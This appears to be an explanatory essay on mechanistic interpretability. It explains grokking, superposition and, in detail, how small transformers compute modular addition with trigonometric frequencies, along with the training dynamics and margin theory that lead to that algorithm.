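# Why the algorithms in modular-addition networks, induction heads and Othello models could be read out

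## What it means to read an algorithm out of a neural network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them until the network's outputs fit a set of examples, so nobody has to state the rule the network follows. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to recover such rules by studying the network's internals. Nanda compares this to turning a compiled program back into source code in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*.

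Researchers often cite three results as proof that people can read an algorithm out of a neural network. Small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, learned to add numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock, and their weights encode a trigonometric procedure for doing so. Language models trained on text contain induction heads, parts that continue a passage by copying what followed the same words earlier. A transformer trained only on lists of Othello moves represented the state of the board in a form that researchers could read. Most networks in everyday use learn from natural data, meaning text, code, played games, driven routes and other records of human activity, rather than data that a program generates from a rule. Whether the three successes carry over to these networks depends on what made the successes possible and on what counts as success.

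*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers in a sense already know every causal fact about a network, because they can measure and change any number in it exactly. But those facts alone don't give an explanation a person can follow. It is also easy to write down a simple algorithm that would solve the network's task. The hard part is showing that the network carries out that algorithm and not a different one that gives the same answers. The paper warns that without this step, an interpretation is a "just-so" story.

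### From tokens to predictions

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, single numbers or moves in a game. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position, a running total that every later layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream out as a sum. Apart from a rescaling step, the stream after the last layer equals the embedding plus everything the attention heads and MLP layers have added. Researchers can therefore separate the terms and examine what each component contributed.

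Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head scores that position and all earlier ones, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and adds to the stream a weighted average of what it copies from those positions. One set of matrices in the head determines where it copies from, and another determines what it copies.

MLP neurons work within a single position. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, sets the result to zero if it is negative (ReLU, the simplest of several functions in use), and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, back to the stream. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible output token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total.

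In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP neurons, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average. In each network, the head gives larger numbers exponentially more weight, then copies the number with the most weight into the output. The head's score for a number rises by about 1.24 per unit, so after the softmax 63 gets about 3.4 times the weight of 62.

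### Why the weights carry no labels

That sentence doesn't appear anywhere in the weight file. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why reading the entries one by one won't produce it. Multiplying a word embedding by an invertible matrix, and the weights that follow by the inverse, can change every coordinate without changing the network's behavior. The seventeenth number in the residual stream therefore has no meaning of its own. If the network represents a feature, meaning a property of the input such as "this text is Python code", the feature will usually correspond to a direction, which is a particular mix of all the coordinates.

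MLP neurons are a partial exception because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes features more likely to line up with single neurons. In language models they often don't, and one neuron responds to several unrelated things.

A leading explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

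In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so reading one feature also picks up about 31% of the value of each neighbour. The two far corners contribute negative amounts, which ReLU removes. The overlap between neighbours is tolerable as long as the features are rare and seldom occur together.

The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a network with more dimensions can pack in many more features. Nanda's example is a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens in a residual stream of 768 dimensions. When a network represents no more features than it has dimensions, the directions can all stay at right angles, as *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes for a version of the same toy network. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons with several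 meanings can arise in other ways. Whatever the cause, we can't expect each neuron in a large network to have a single meaning.

### Lookup tables, rules and grokking

A network can also get all its training examples right without containing a general rule. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the input is a string of thirty 1s and 0s. The correct output is 1 if the first three digits contain an odd number of 1s, and the other 27 digits don't affect it. A lookup table of the 1,200 training strings would give the correct output for all of them but wouldn't help with the other billion or so possible strings, which the rule also covers.

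The network passed through both stages. Early on, it had large weights on all thirty digits and did well on the training strings but no better than chance on new ones. Later, the weights on the noise digits shrank to almost nothing because of weight decay, a training penalty that steadily shrinks weights that do little to reduce the training error. Most of the weights changed smoothly throughout, but accuracy on new strings jumped when the last of the noise weights disappeared.

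Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named this late jump grokking in their paper *Grokking*. They trained two-layer transformers to fill in the blanks of operation tables, such as the table for division modulo 97. Every number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the inputs did not show that 5 comes after 4. One network trained on half of the division table fitted that half in under 1,000 steps, showed very little sign of generalising before step 100,000, and got the other half right only near step 1,000,000.

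That run used no weight decay, to emphasise how late the jump can come. On another table, for combining permutations, weight decay more than halved the number of examples the network needed compared with most other settings. Operations that give the same answer when the inputs are swapped tended to need fewer examples than similar operations that don't. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network memorised its training examples but never made the jump in the allotted training time, even with 95% of the table.

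Later work showed that grokking is not specific to arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic data. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and Gaussian processes. Pearce and colleagues trained over a thousand networks on the thirty-digit task and found that the delay disappeared whenever the network size, the amount of data or the weight decay was slightly off. The delay therefore depends mostly on training settings. Reading an algorithm out of a network depends on what the network has learned by the end of training, because a network that still holds a table of memorized answers has no short rule to find.

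### Three kinds of evidence

If a network follows a rule, the most direct way to find it is to study the weights. In the networks that pick the largest of four numbers, multiplying certain weight matrices together gives a 64-by-64 table of how strongly each number attracts attention. The strongest pattern in that table, attention rising with the size of the number, was about 620 times as strong as the next. Few cases are this clear, and a suggestive pattern can mislead. Pearce and colleagues found a small network that had the regular waves typical of the addition algorithm but had gone back to memorising.

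Linear probes use activations instead, the intermediate numbers that a network computes for a given input. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the general method, in which researchers train a separate classifier to predict some property of the input from the activations. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the activations, which limits how much it can compute itself. If it predicts well on new inputs, the activations contain information about the property.

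Activations may contain information that the network doesn't use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences whose main verbs were all in the past tense. Tense could not help with that task, yet a probe recovered it from one of these networks with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The probe's accuracy was 82.9% on a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with, since the probe reached only 61.4% on networks of the same type that started with random vectors.

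To find out what the output depends on, researchers have to change something inside the network. Ablation removes an internal quantity, for example by setting it to zero, while patching replaces it with the value it takes on another input. Gross and colleagues zeroed the part of the attention score that depends on a number's position in the sequence. Average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%, which is good evidence that order plays no role. Ablation can also test whether the network uses what a probe finds. If a probe reads an activation h along the direction w, researchers can replace h with h − (h·w / |w|²) w, which removes what the probe was reading, and check whether the network still performs the task. A drop in performance is informative, but the absence of one is harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues note, a second pathway may carry the same information.

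### Four tests for a clean extraction

None of these methods settles how much of a network one has to explain before claiming to have read its algorithm. An extraction is clean if the description passes four tests.

1. It is much shorter than a list of cases. For the largest of four numbers, the list has 64⁴ entries, about 16.8 million. Gross and colleagues put figures on the saving. Proving a network's accuracy by running every input takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. A proof that treats where the head copies from and what it copies as separate problems takes about 2²⁵, roughly four million times fewer.
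2. It predicts the outputs over the whole input range. A few well-chosen examples won't do. Addition modulo 113 has only 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can check them all. For text they can only sample from the training distribution, meaning the set of examples a network learns from, with how often each kind occurs.
3. Putting it in place of the network's own parts preserves performance. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, substituted their formula for the logits of an addition network, and the error on unseen inputs went down slightly. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* is a related procedure for cases without a formula. An explanation implies that certain activations are interchangeable, so one swaps them between inputs and checks that the behaviour survives.
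4. It leaves little of the behaviour unexplained. A substitute can get every answer right and still miss part of how the network scores the wrong ones. The usual unit of explanation in larger models is a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that together carry out one identifiable computation. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

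Passing all four at once is hard even in tiny networks. The proof with 2²⁵ operations guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%, while the true accuracy is 99.92%. A still shorter proof, at about 2²¹ operations, guarantees only 70.2%. The guarantees fall short because the weights contain small leftovers in which Gross and colleagues could find no structure. These look harmless in practice, but a proof has to cover the case where they combine in the worst possible way. The network has only one attention head and its algorithm fits in one line, so it seems wise to treat "clean" as a matter of degree.

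### Candidate conditions

Several things might explain why some networks come close to passing and others don't:

- The possible inputs form a finite set, small enough to go through one by one.
- The task has symmetry, so that some change to the inputs leaves the answer alone or shifts it in a predictable way. Swapping the two numbers in a sum is an example.
- The network learns a single task, and its parts have no other job to do.
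- The network is small, with few layers, heads and neurons to search.
- Training discourages memorising, for instance through weight decay or a larger set of examples.
- Researchers know the ground truth, meaning the correct rule or hidden state behind the data, independently of the network, and so have some idea what to look for.

The modular-addition networks meet all six conditions at once, so they cannot by themselves show which of the six mattered.

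## Modular addition: an algorithm read from the weights

Addition modulo 7 uses only the numbers 0 to 6, and after 6 the count starts again, so 3 + 5 = 1. Nanda and colleagues trained small transformers on addition modulo 113 and worked out from the weights how the networks do it. The networks convert the numbers into angles and add the angles. Nanda told the podcast AXRP that finding this took a week and a half of staring at the weights, plus another week or two of refinement, and that it was "emphatically not obvious in foresight".

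### Adding by turning

The seven numbers can be placed evenly around a circle, with 0 at the starting point. Each number a then stands for a turn of a/7 of the full circle. A turn of 3/7 followed by a turn of 5/7 makes 8/7, which ends at the same point as 1/7. A full turn returns to the starting point, so the wrap-around needs no separate step.

A network can hold a turn as two numbers, its cosine and its sine. The algorithm has three steps:

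1. The embedding table replaces each number a with cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p. Here p is the modulus and k is the frequency, a whole number that sets how many times the points go round the circle as a runs from 0 to p.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the values for a and b into the cosine and sine of the total turn, using two identities from school trigonometry:
   - cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
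   - sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For each candidate answer c, the output matrices turn back by c and take the cosine of the turn that remains: cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). If c is the right answer, no turn remains and the cosine is 1, the largest value it can have.

The first step is easy because the network needs the sine function's values at only p points, and a lookup table can store any p values equally well. The third step is also easy because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the weights can store, so the network only has to take a weighted sum. Nanda described the second step as the hard part, since it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input.

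Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5 at frequency 1. The cosine and sine are −0.90 and 0.43 for the number 3, and −0.22 and −0.97 for the number 5. The identities combine these into 0.62 and 0.78, which are the cosine and sine for the number 1. The third step then gives each candidate a score:

| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
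| **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer beats its neighbours by only 1 to 0.62, and after the softmax it gets about 1.5 times the probability of each. With all three frequencies it gets about 33 times the probability of any other answer. Each wrong answer that does well at one frequency does badly at another. (Frequencies 4, 5 and 6 would add nothing here, because their cosines repeat those of 3, 2 and 1.)

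Modulo 113, a single frequency separates the answers much less well. At frequency 14, a candidate that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. At frequency 35, it scores −0.99. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses five of the 56 distinct frequencies. If all five count equally, the candidate that is wrong by 8 totals about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

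### The network and its training

The input tokens are a, b and an equals sign. The network's answer is the number with the highest logit at the equals sign. The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons, and a residual stream of 128 dimensions. Nanda and colleagues left out the rescaling step that transformers usually have, which makes the weights easier to analyse.

The training set was a random 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830, and the remaining pairs were the test set. Each training step used the whole training set, and training ran for 40,000 steps with fairly strong weight decay. The network soon got all its training pairs right, but its accuracy on the test set stayed low until around step 10,000, then rose to nearly 100%.

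### Evidence in the weights

The embedding table holds a list of 113 values, one per input number, for each of the 128 coordinates in the residual stream. Any such list can be written as a constant plus waves at the 56 frequencies, and an unstructured list needs all of them. The trained table had sizeable waves at only six frequencies, and the rest of the network made significant use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Attention scores, neuron activations and logits also rose and fell regularly with the inputs a and b. Waves alone would be weak evidence, since Pearce and colleagues also found them in a memorising network.

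The output end of the network gives stronger evidence. Multiplying its last two weight matrices produces a 113-by-512 table of how much each neuron adds to the logit of each candidate. Describing a table of this size could take 113 independent patterns, but this one needs only about ten, a cosine and a sine over the candidates for each of the five frequencies. The part these patterns miss has a norm less than 0.55% of the whole table's.

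Each pattern has a corresponding weighted sum of neurons, whose value the algorithm predicts. For every pair of inputs, the sum that feeds the cos(wc) pattern should be proportional to cos(w(a+b)), which equals cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). The two coefficients should therefore be equal in size and opposite in sign. At frequency 14, the sum's two main terms were 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb). Across all ten sums, the predicted cosine or sine explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance.

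Individual neurons are also consistent with this algorithm. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula made only of sines and cosines of a single frequency, and products of two such terms, explains more than 85% of the variance. The 44 neurons that belong to frequency 14 send their output almost entirely to the two patterns of that frequency.

The network produces about 1.44 million logits, one for each candidate answer c on each pair of inputs a and b. A sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a+b−c)), with one fitted coefficient per frequency w, explains 95% of their variance.

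To check that the network depends on these structures, Nanda and colleagues replaced or deleted parts of it and measured the loss, which is lower when the network gives the right answer a higher probability. A network that gave all 113 candidate answers equal probability would have a loss of 4.73.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their one-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
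| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' output | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Delete those ten directions | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits with the five-cosine formula | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

Deleting the ten directions makes the network perform worse than guessing uniformly at random, so the rest of the network can't do the task. The improvements are small in absolute terms because the loss was already tiny, but they suggest that the parts of the network outside the formula are mostly noise that makes the right answer slightly less likely.

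Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm with three or four key frequencies each. The frequencies differed from run to run, and Nanda called the choice basically arbitrary. All the networks that generalised after Nanda and colleagues trained them with weight decay had learned some version of the algorithm, including two-layer networks and networks that added modulo 53 or 109. These results don't explain why training arrives at waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that a network's ability to represent addition with waves doesn't imply that training will find them.

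### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Once they knew the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could go back through training and measure how much of it was already there. They used two measures. The restricted loss keeps only the key frequencies in the logits and tests what the network can do with those. The excluded loss deletes the key frequencies and tests how well the network still does on its training pairs. Memorised answers should mostly survive that deletion, because nothing ties them to five particular frequencies. The two measures divide training into three phases:

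- **Memorisation (up to step 1,400).** The training loss and the excluded loss fall together, so the network is fitting its examples without the key frequencies. On unseen pairs it does worse than even guessing, because it gives confident answers that are wrong.
- **Circuit formation (steps 1,400 to 9,400).** The training and test losses barely move. Meanwhile the excluded loss rises and the restricted loss starts to fall, which means that the answers on the training pairs increasingly depend on the trigonometric algorithm. The weights shrink slowly.
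- **Cleanup (steps 9,400 to 14,000).** The test loss suddenly drops and the weights shrink much faster. The embedding and output tables become far more concentrated on a few frequencies.

The jump in accuracy therefore came after most of the algorithm had formed. Nanda attributes the delay to the memorised part, which adds so much noise on unseen pairs that the network gets them wrong, even though the circuit would otherwise give the right answer.

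Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, found similar hidden progress in networks with one hidden layer and no attention. They trained 20 of these to add modulo 31, using a different training method. During a window they had fixed in advance, every network got all its training pairs right and its training loss varied by less than 8%, yet accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to over 90%. They also fitted a new output layer to the hidden neurons at various points, using only the training pairs. The refitted layer reached 90% on unseen pairs more than 3,000 steps before the network itself did, so here too the useful internal features formed before the network could use them to answer accurately.

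Weight decay is a natural explanation for the switch. A memorised table needs more weight the more pairs it stores, while the algorithm needs the same amount for any number of pairs, so with enough examples the algorithm can fit them with less weight. The effect of the amount of data is consistent with this. Networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs generalised without delay, while those trained on 10% or 20% hadn't generalised after 40,000 steps. When the modulus was 53, the full table had only 2,809 entries and the usual weight decay was too weak. The networks generalised only when Nanda and colleagues made it five times stronger.

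Without weight decay, the main network memorised the 30% of pairs it was trained on and never generalised. Its excluded loss didn't rise, so the circuit apparently never formed. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, could replace weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights could not. Nanda and colleagues suspect that this penalty favours using few neurons, whereas the trigonometric algorithm needs many.

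*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) later traced that failure to rounding errors. Once a network gets every training pair right, it can keep reducing its loss by scaling up all its logits. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding anything smaller than 2⁻²³ to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. When the correct logit leads the others by more than roughly 16, the computed loss is therefore exactly zero, and the training signal for the correct answer disappears. Prieto and colleagues replaced the softmax with a function that grows more slowly. Networks trained on 40% of the pairs modulo 113 then generalised without weight decay, even as their weights grew substantially. Regularisation is therefore not strictly necessary for generalisation, though it was in the original set-up.

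Whether a network's weights are readable is a separate question from whether it generalises. Before cleanup, the main network's weights mixed the algorithm with memorised answers, which have no short description. Cleanup removed most of the memorised answers. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed the process inside single neurons of one-hidden-layer networks that added modulo 23. During memorisation, a neuron's weights mix several frequencies. One gradually comes to dominate, and weight decay prunes the others until the weights are close to a single wave.

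Researchers who already know what to look for can sometimes recover the algorithm without cleanup. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer to add modulo 97 and gave 30% of the examples wrong answers. The networks never generalised, and their accuracy on unseen pairs was 0.40%, below the 1% expected from guessing. Swaroop then extracted the strongest frequency and the phases (the starting angles of the waves) from each neuron's weights, and built a new network that replaced those weights with ideal waves of the same frequency and phases. It scored 95.8%. The original weights therefore contained a usable version of the algorithm, even though the networks' behaviour showed no sign of it. But the procedure relied on a template that earlier researchers had found in cleaner networks. Nanda acknowledged a similar limitation in the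 restricted and excluded losses, which nobody could have defined without first understanding the finished circuit.

### How ReLU neurons multiply

Nanda and colleagues showed what the inputs and outputs of the MLP neurons are, but not how the neurons compute one from the other. The algorithm needs products such as cos(wa)cos(wb), but a ReLU neuron only takes a weighted sum and replaces it with zero if it is negative, which doesn't look much like multiplication.

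Two of the four attention heads compute some of the products. In each, the share of attention that goes to a rather than b varies as a wave in the two numbers. The head multiplies this share by what it copies, which is also a wave, so its output contains products of waves. One head does this mainly for frequency 35 and the other mainly for frequency 52. The remaining two heads only amplify the waves from the embedding table, so the products for the other three frequencies must come from the neurons.

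Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how neurons can do this in a simpler type of network, where attention always gives half its weight to a and half to b. Their main example adds modulo 59 and has four key frequencies. Because the attention is fixed, the neurons receive the midpoint of the line between the two points on the circle. Its direction is either half the total angle, w(a+b)/2, or the opposite direction. Doubling the angle gives w(a+b) in either case. For 3 and 5 modulo 7, the points are at 154 and 257 degrees and the midpoint is at 206 degrees. Doubling gives 411 degrees, which is the same as 51 degrees, the position of the number 1.

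The neurons therefore have to double an angle. Each neuron has its own phase φ and computes ReLU(cos(θ + φ)), apart from a scale factor, where θ = w(a+b)/2. ReLU keeps the positive half of the wave and sets the rest to zero, which introduces a component that oscillates twice as fast, cos(2θ + 2φ). The neuron then adds its output to the logit of each candidate c with a weight proportional to cos(wc + 2φ). The product of these two cosines is half of cos(w(a+b−c)) plus half of a second cosine that depends on φ. If the neurons' phases are spread evenly around the circle, the terms that depend on φ cancel in the sum, leaving a multiple of cos(w(a+b−c)), the score that the algorithm needs.

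A sum over many evenly spread neurons approximates an integral, in the same way that thin rectangles approximate the area under a curve:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)), with φ running from −π to π.

Each neuron supplies one rectangle in the approximation of an integral. The weights match this description closely. In the main example, the output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase, as the formula requires, and the rectangles' total area differed from the true integral by 3% to 5%.

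Yip and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the error without running every input through the neurons. The limit was between 48% and 70% of the integral, depending on the frequency. This is lower than the 100% that would follow from knowing nothing, but far above the actual error, because the phases are not perfectly evenly spaced and the proof could not show that a crowded stretch makes up for a sparse one next to it.

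ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and if the phases are evenly spread, the x/2 terms cancel. The network should then work with any function that gives x and −x the same output. He and colleagues tested this by replacing ReLU in a trained network with the absolute value, the square or the fourth power. Accuracy stayed at 100% without further training. With x or x³ it fell to about 4%, which is chance level for addition modulo 23. The square also makes it easier to see where the products come from, because (x + y)² contains 2xy. The absolute value is a rough substitute for the square.

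The exact shape of the waves seems to matter less. The input weights in Swaroop's networks jumped between two levels, more like a square wave than a cosine. But in the network trained on correct answers, accuracy stayed above 99.9% when the weights were replaced with either a square wave or a cosine.

The integration account doesn't cover every network. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron wrote the same frequency it read, and in 78 of those 100, the phase doubling held well at every key frequency. Across the 100, the integration error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies. These networks had fixed attention, unlike the one Nanda and colleagues analysed, so applying the account to that network is a reasonable inference rather than a direct result. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), which discovered the averaging method, calls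 it the "pizza" algorithm and calls the original method the "clock". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats both as versions of a single algorithm.

### Applying the four tests

The description is short, with five frequencies and five coefficients replacing a table of 12,769 sums. The reduction is smaller for the neurons. Before the integration account, researchers could describe what the neurons did only by running every possible input through them. Yip and colleagues reduced this work to an amount proportional to the number of weights, but their guarantee is loose.

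The formula covers all 12,769 input pairs, and its answers can be verified without checking each pair. No cosine exceeds 1, and because 113 is prime, each cosine in the sum reaches 1 only when c equals a + b modulo 113. So if the coefficients are positive, the right answer scores highest for every pair. The trained network also makes almost no mistakes, so it agrees with the formula on nearly every pair. Predicting the network's errors would have been a harder test of the formula than predicting its correct sums, but there were hardly any errors to predict.

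The formula also passes the replacement test, since substituting it for the network's logits reduces the loss. The evidence for the intermediate steps is a bit weaker. Replacing the 433 well-described neurons with their formulas raises the loss by only 3%, but that test left the other 79 neurons unchanged.

The formula explains all but 5% of the variance in the logits. The analysis ignores a direct path around the neurons. Deleting that path doesn't change the network's accuracy, but it raises the loss almost fourfold, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷.

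Describing each neuron only by its largest wave can miss structure that affects the output. In the networks with fixed attention, the midpoint lies close to the centre of the circle when a and b are nearly opposite each other, so the signal should be weak for those pairs. A formula that included this weakness explained 86% of the variance in the logits of Yip and colleagues' main example, while the original formula, which left it out, explained 98%, even though the neurons appeared to implement the averaging method. Yip and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a faint second wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency, which strengthens the right answer for exactly the pairs where the main signal is weak.

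He and colleagues also found a pattern in the scores of the wrong answers. In an idealised network that squares its inputs and uses every frequency equally, the candidates 2a and 2b each get half the bonus of the right answer. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, those candidates are 6 and 3. The formula with five cosines predicts no such bonus, although the same answer scores highest in both descriptions.

How much the formula explains also depends on how the network was trained. Nanda and colleagues trained three networks with light dropout instead of weight decay. These networks got about 99.6% of the sums right, but the formula explained only 71% to 74% of the variance in their logits, even with eight or nine key frequencies. The formula explained 63.9% of the variance for one network trained on 80% of all pairs with the usual weight decay, although that network was right more than 99.95% of the time.

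## Why the addition table leads training to that algorithm

A network can get the sums right without using waves. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) constructed weights that give every correct answer without being concentrated on a few frequencies. Training doesn't produce weights like these, so something in the data or the training process must favour waves.

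Most of the networks were trained on only part of the addition table, but that part covered the whole of a small, finite set of numbers evenly. Nanda and colleagues trained on a random 30% of the pairs modulo 113, and Swaroop on 30% of the pairs modulo 97. Modulo 113, each number is the first addend in 113 pairs, and each answer is correct for 113 pairs, so a random 30% contains each first addend and each answer about 34 times. Swaroop ensured even coverage of the answers by taking the same share of pairs for each one.

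### From even sampling to waves

In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues derive the waves from the training data without assuming them. They study a network with one hidden layer and no attention. Each neuron has three lists of p weights: u has one entry for each value of a, v one for each value of b, and z one for each candidate answer c. Given a and b, the neuron applies its activation function to u(a) + v(b). For each c, it then multiplies the result by z(c) and adds the product to the logit of c.

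For small weights, a smooth activation function that is zero at zero behaves like a multiple of its input plus a multiple of its input squared. The squared part supplies the product of u(a) and v(b), so what the neuron adds to the correct logit contains u(a)v(b)z(a+b), with a+b taken modulo p. Training pushes u(a) in whichever direction increases this product, averaged over the values of b that occur with a. If all pairs are equally common, the rate of change is

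du(a)/dt ≈ C · [average over b of v(b)z(a+b) − (average of v)(average of z)] − λu(a),

where C is a constant and λ is the strength of weight decay. The equations for v and z have the same form. The linear part of the activation function would normally contribute larger terms, but here they cancel. Whatever a is, every answer is equally likely, so the network gains nothing by looking at a alone.

The average in this equation pairs each entry of v with the entry of z that lies a places further along. A cyclic shift moves a list along by a places, and entries that drop off one end come back at the other. It can be written as a matrix S(a). Shifting by 2 places and then by 3 gives the same result as shifting by 3 and then by 2, so S(2)S(3) = S(3)S(2) = S(5). Because all these matrices commute, they share a set of eigenvectors, which are lists that each matrix only multiplies by a number. These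 eigenvectors are the waves of the Fourier basis. Shifting a wave changes its starting angle but not its frequency.

Cosines show what follows from this. With w = 2πk/p as before,

average over b of cos(wb) · cos(w(a+b)) = ½ cos(wa).

If v and z are waves of frequency k, they push u towards a wave of frequency k. If their frequencies differ, the average is zero for every a. Each frequency therefore develops almost independently of the others. Once the starting angles are aligned, the strengths U, V and Z of one frequency in the three lists follow

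dU/dt = CVZ − λU, dV/dt = CUZ − λV, dZ/dt = CUV − λZ.

Suppose all three strengths equal R. Then R grows if it starts above λ/C and shrinks to zero if it starts below. R also grows faster as it gets larger, so the first frequency to grow quickly in a neuron soon becomes much stronger than the others. Weight decay sets the threshold, and the random starting weights determine which frequencies exceed it. In the networks that Wang and colleagues trained, most neurons did shrink towards zero, and those that grew were each dominated by one frequency.

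The derivation assumes even sampling and small weights, and it applies only to the part of training in which these terms dominate. Wang and colleagues compared the predicted direction of change with the actual gradient in networks trained modulo 113 on 80% of the pairs. The cosine similarity was about 0.9, where 1 would mean identical directions. They also trained a network with 50 neurons on the full table modulo 7. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and for 93% of those the simplified equations led to the same frequency. The method can also predict patterns before anyone looks for them. For XOR, an operation on binary digits, it gives a different set of basic patterns, which then appeared in trained networks.

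The derivation suggests that networks using the tanh activation function, which has no squared term near zero, should do badly on unseen pairs. Some did, but Swaroop trained tanh networks that got 99.6% of unseen pairs right. The squared term evidently matters for how these networks start to learn, but in some set-ups a network can apparently learn the task without it. The derivation doesn't strictly cover ReLU, because ReLU isn't smooth at zero, although experiments with ReLU gave similar results.

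Wang and colleagues also estimated the error from training on only part of the table. Suppose the training set is a random fraction ρ of the pairs, and a fraction α of its answers have been replaced at random. On average, the useful term is then 1 − α times its full-table value, and the sampling error averages out to zero. The variance of that error is at most proportional to

(1 − ρ + α) / (ρp³).

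With no wrong answers, going from 80% of the pairs to 30% makes this about nine times as large. The bound does not guarantee that the useful term exceeds the sampling error when the weights are very small, because part of the error shrinks in proportion to the weights, while the useful term shrinks with their square. The measured similarity of 0.9 is better evidence that partial sampling does little harm, though only for networks trained on 80% of the pairs.

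### The solution with the largest margin

Morwani and colleagues worked out what the best possible solution looks like, rather than how training gets there. A network's margin on a pair is the logit of the right answer minus the highest wrong logit. Its margin on the table is its smallest margin on any pair. Larger weights give larger margins, so they compare networks whose weights have the same total size. They cite an earlier theorem that, if training penalises weight size only very slightly, the networks with the lowest possible training loss come close to the largest possible margin.

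Their own theorem is about networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs. The modulus is an odd prime p, the training set is the full table, and there are at least 4(p−1) neurons. Any such network with the largest possible margin has two properties:

- Each neuron's three lists are waves of a single frequency, and the starting angle of the output wave is the sum of the starting angles of the two input waves.
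- Each of the (p−1)/2 distinct frequencies appears in at least one neuron.

The proof sets up a game against an opponent who chooses how often each pair comes up, trying to make the average margin as small as possible. No pair in the table is special, so a natural guess is that the opponent uses all pairs equally often. The average gap between the right logit and the wrong ones is then a sum of separate contributions from the neurons. Each neuron's contribution is a sum over frequencies, where each term is the product of three strengths, one from each list.

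If the neuron's total size is fixed, this sum is largest when the neuron uses only one frequency. Splitting the weights equally between two frequencies multiplies each strength by 0.71 and each product by 0.35, so the two products add up to only 0.71 of the single-frequency value. Morwani and colleagues combined single-frequency neurons into a network that has the same margin on every pair, so the opponent gains nothing by favouring some pairs, which confirms the guess.

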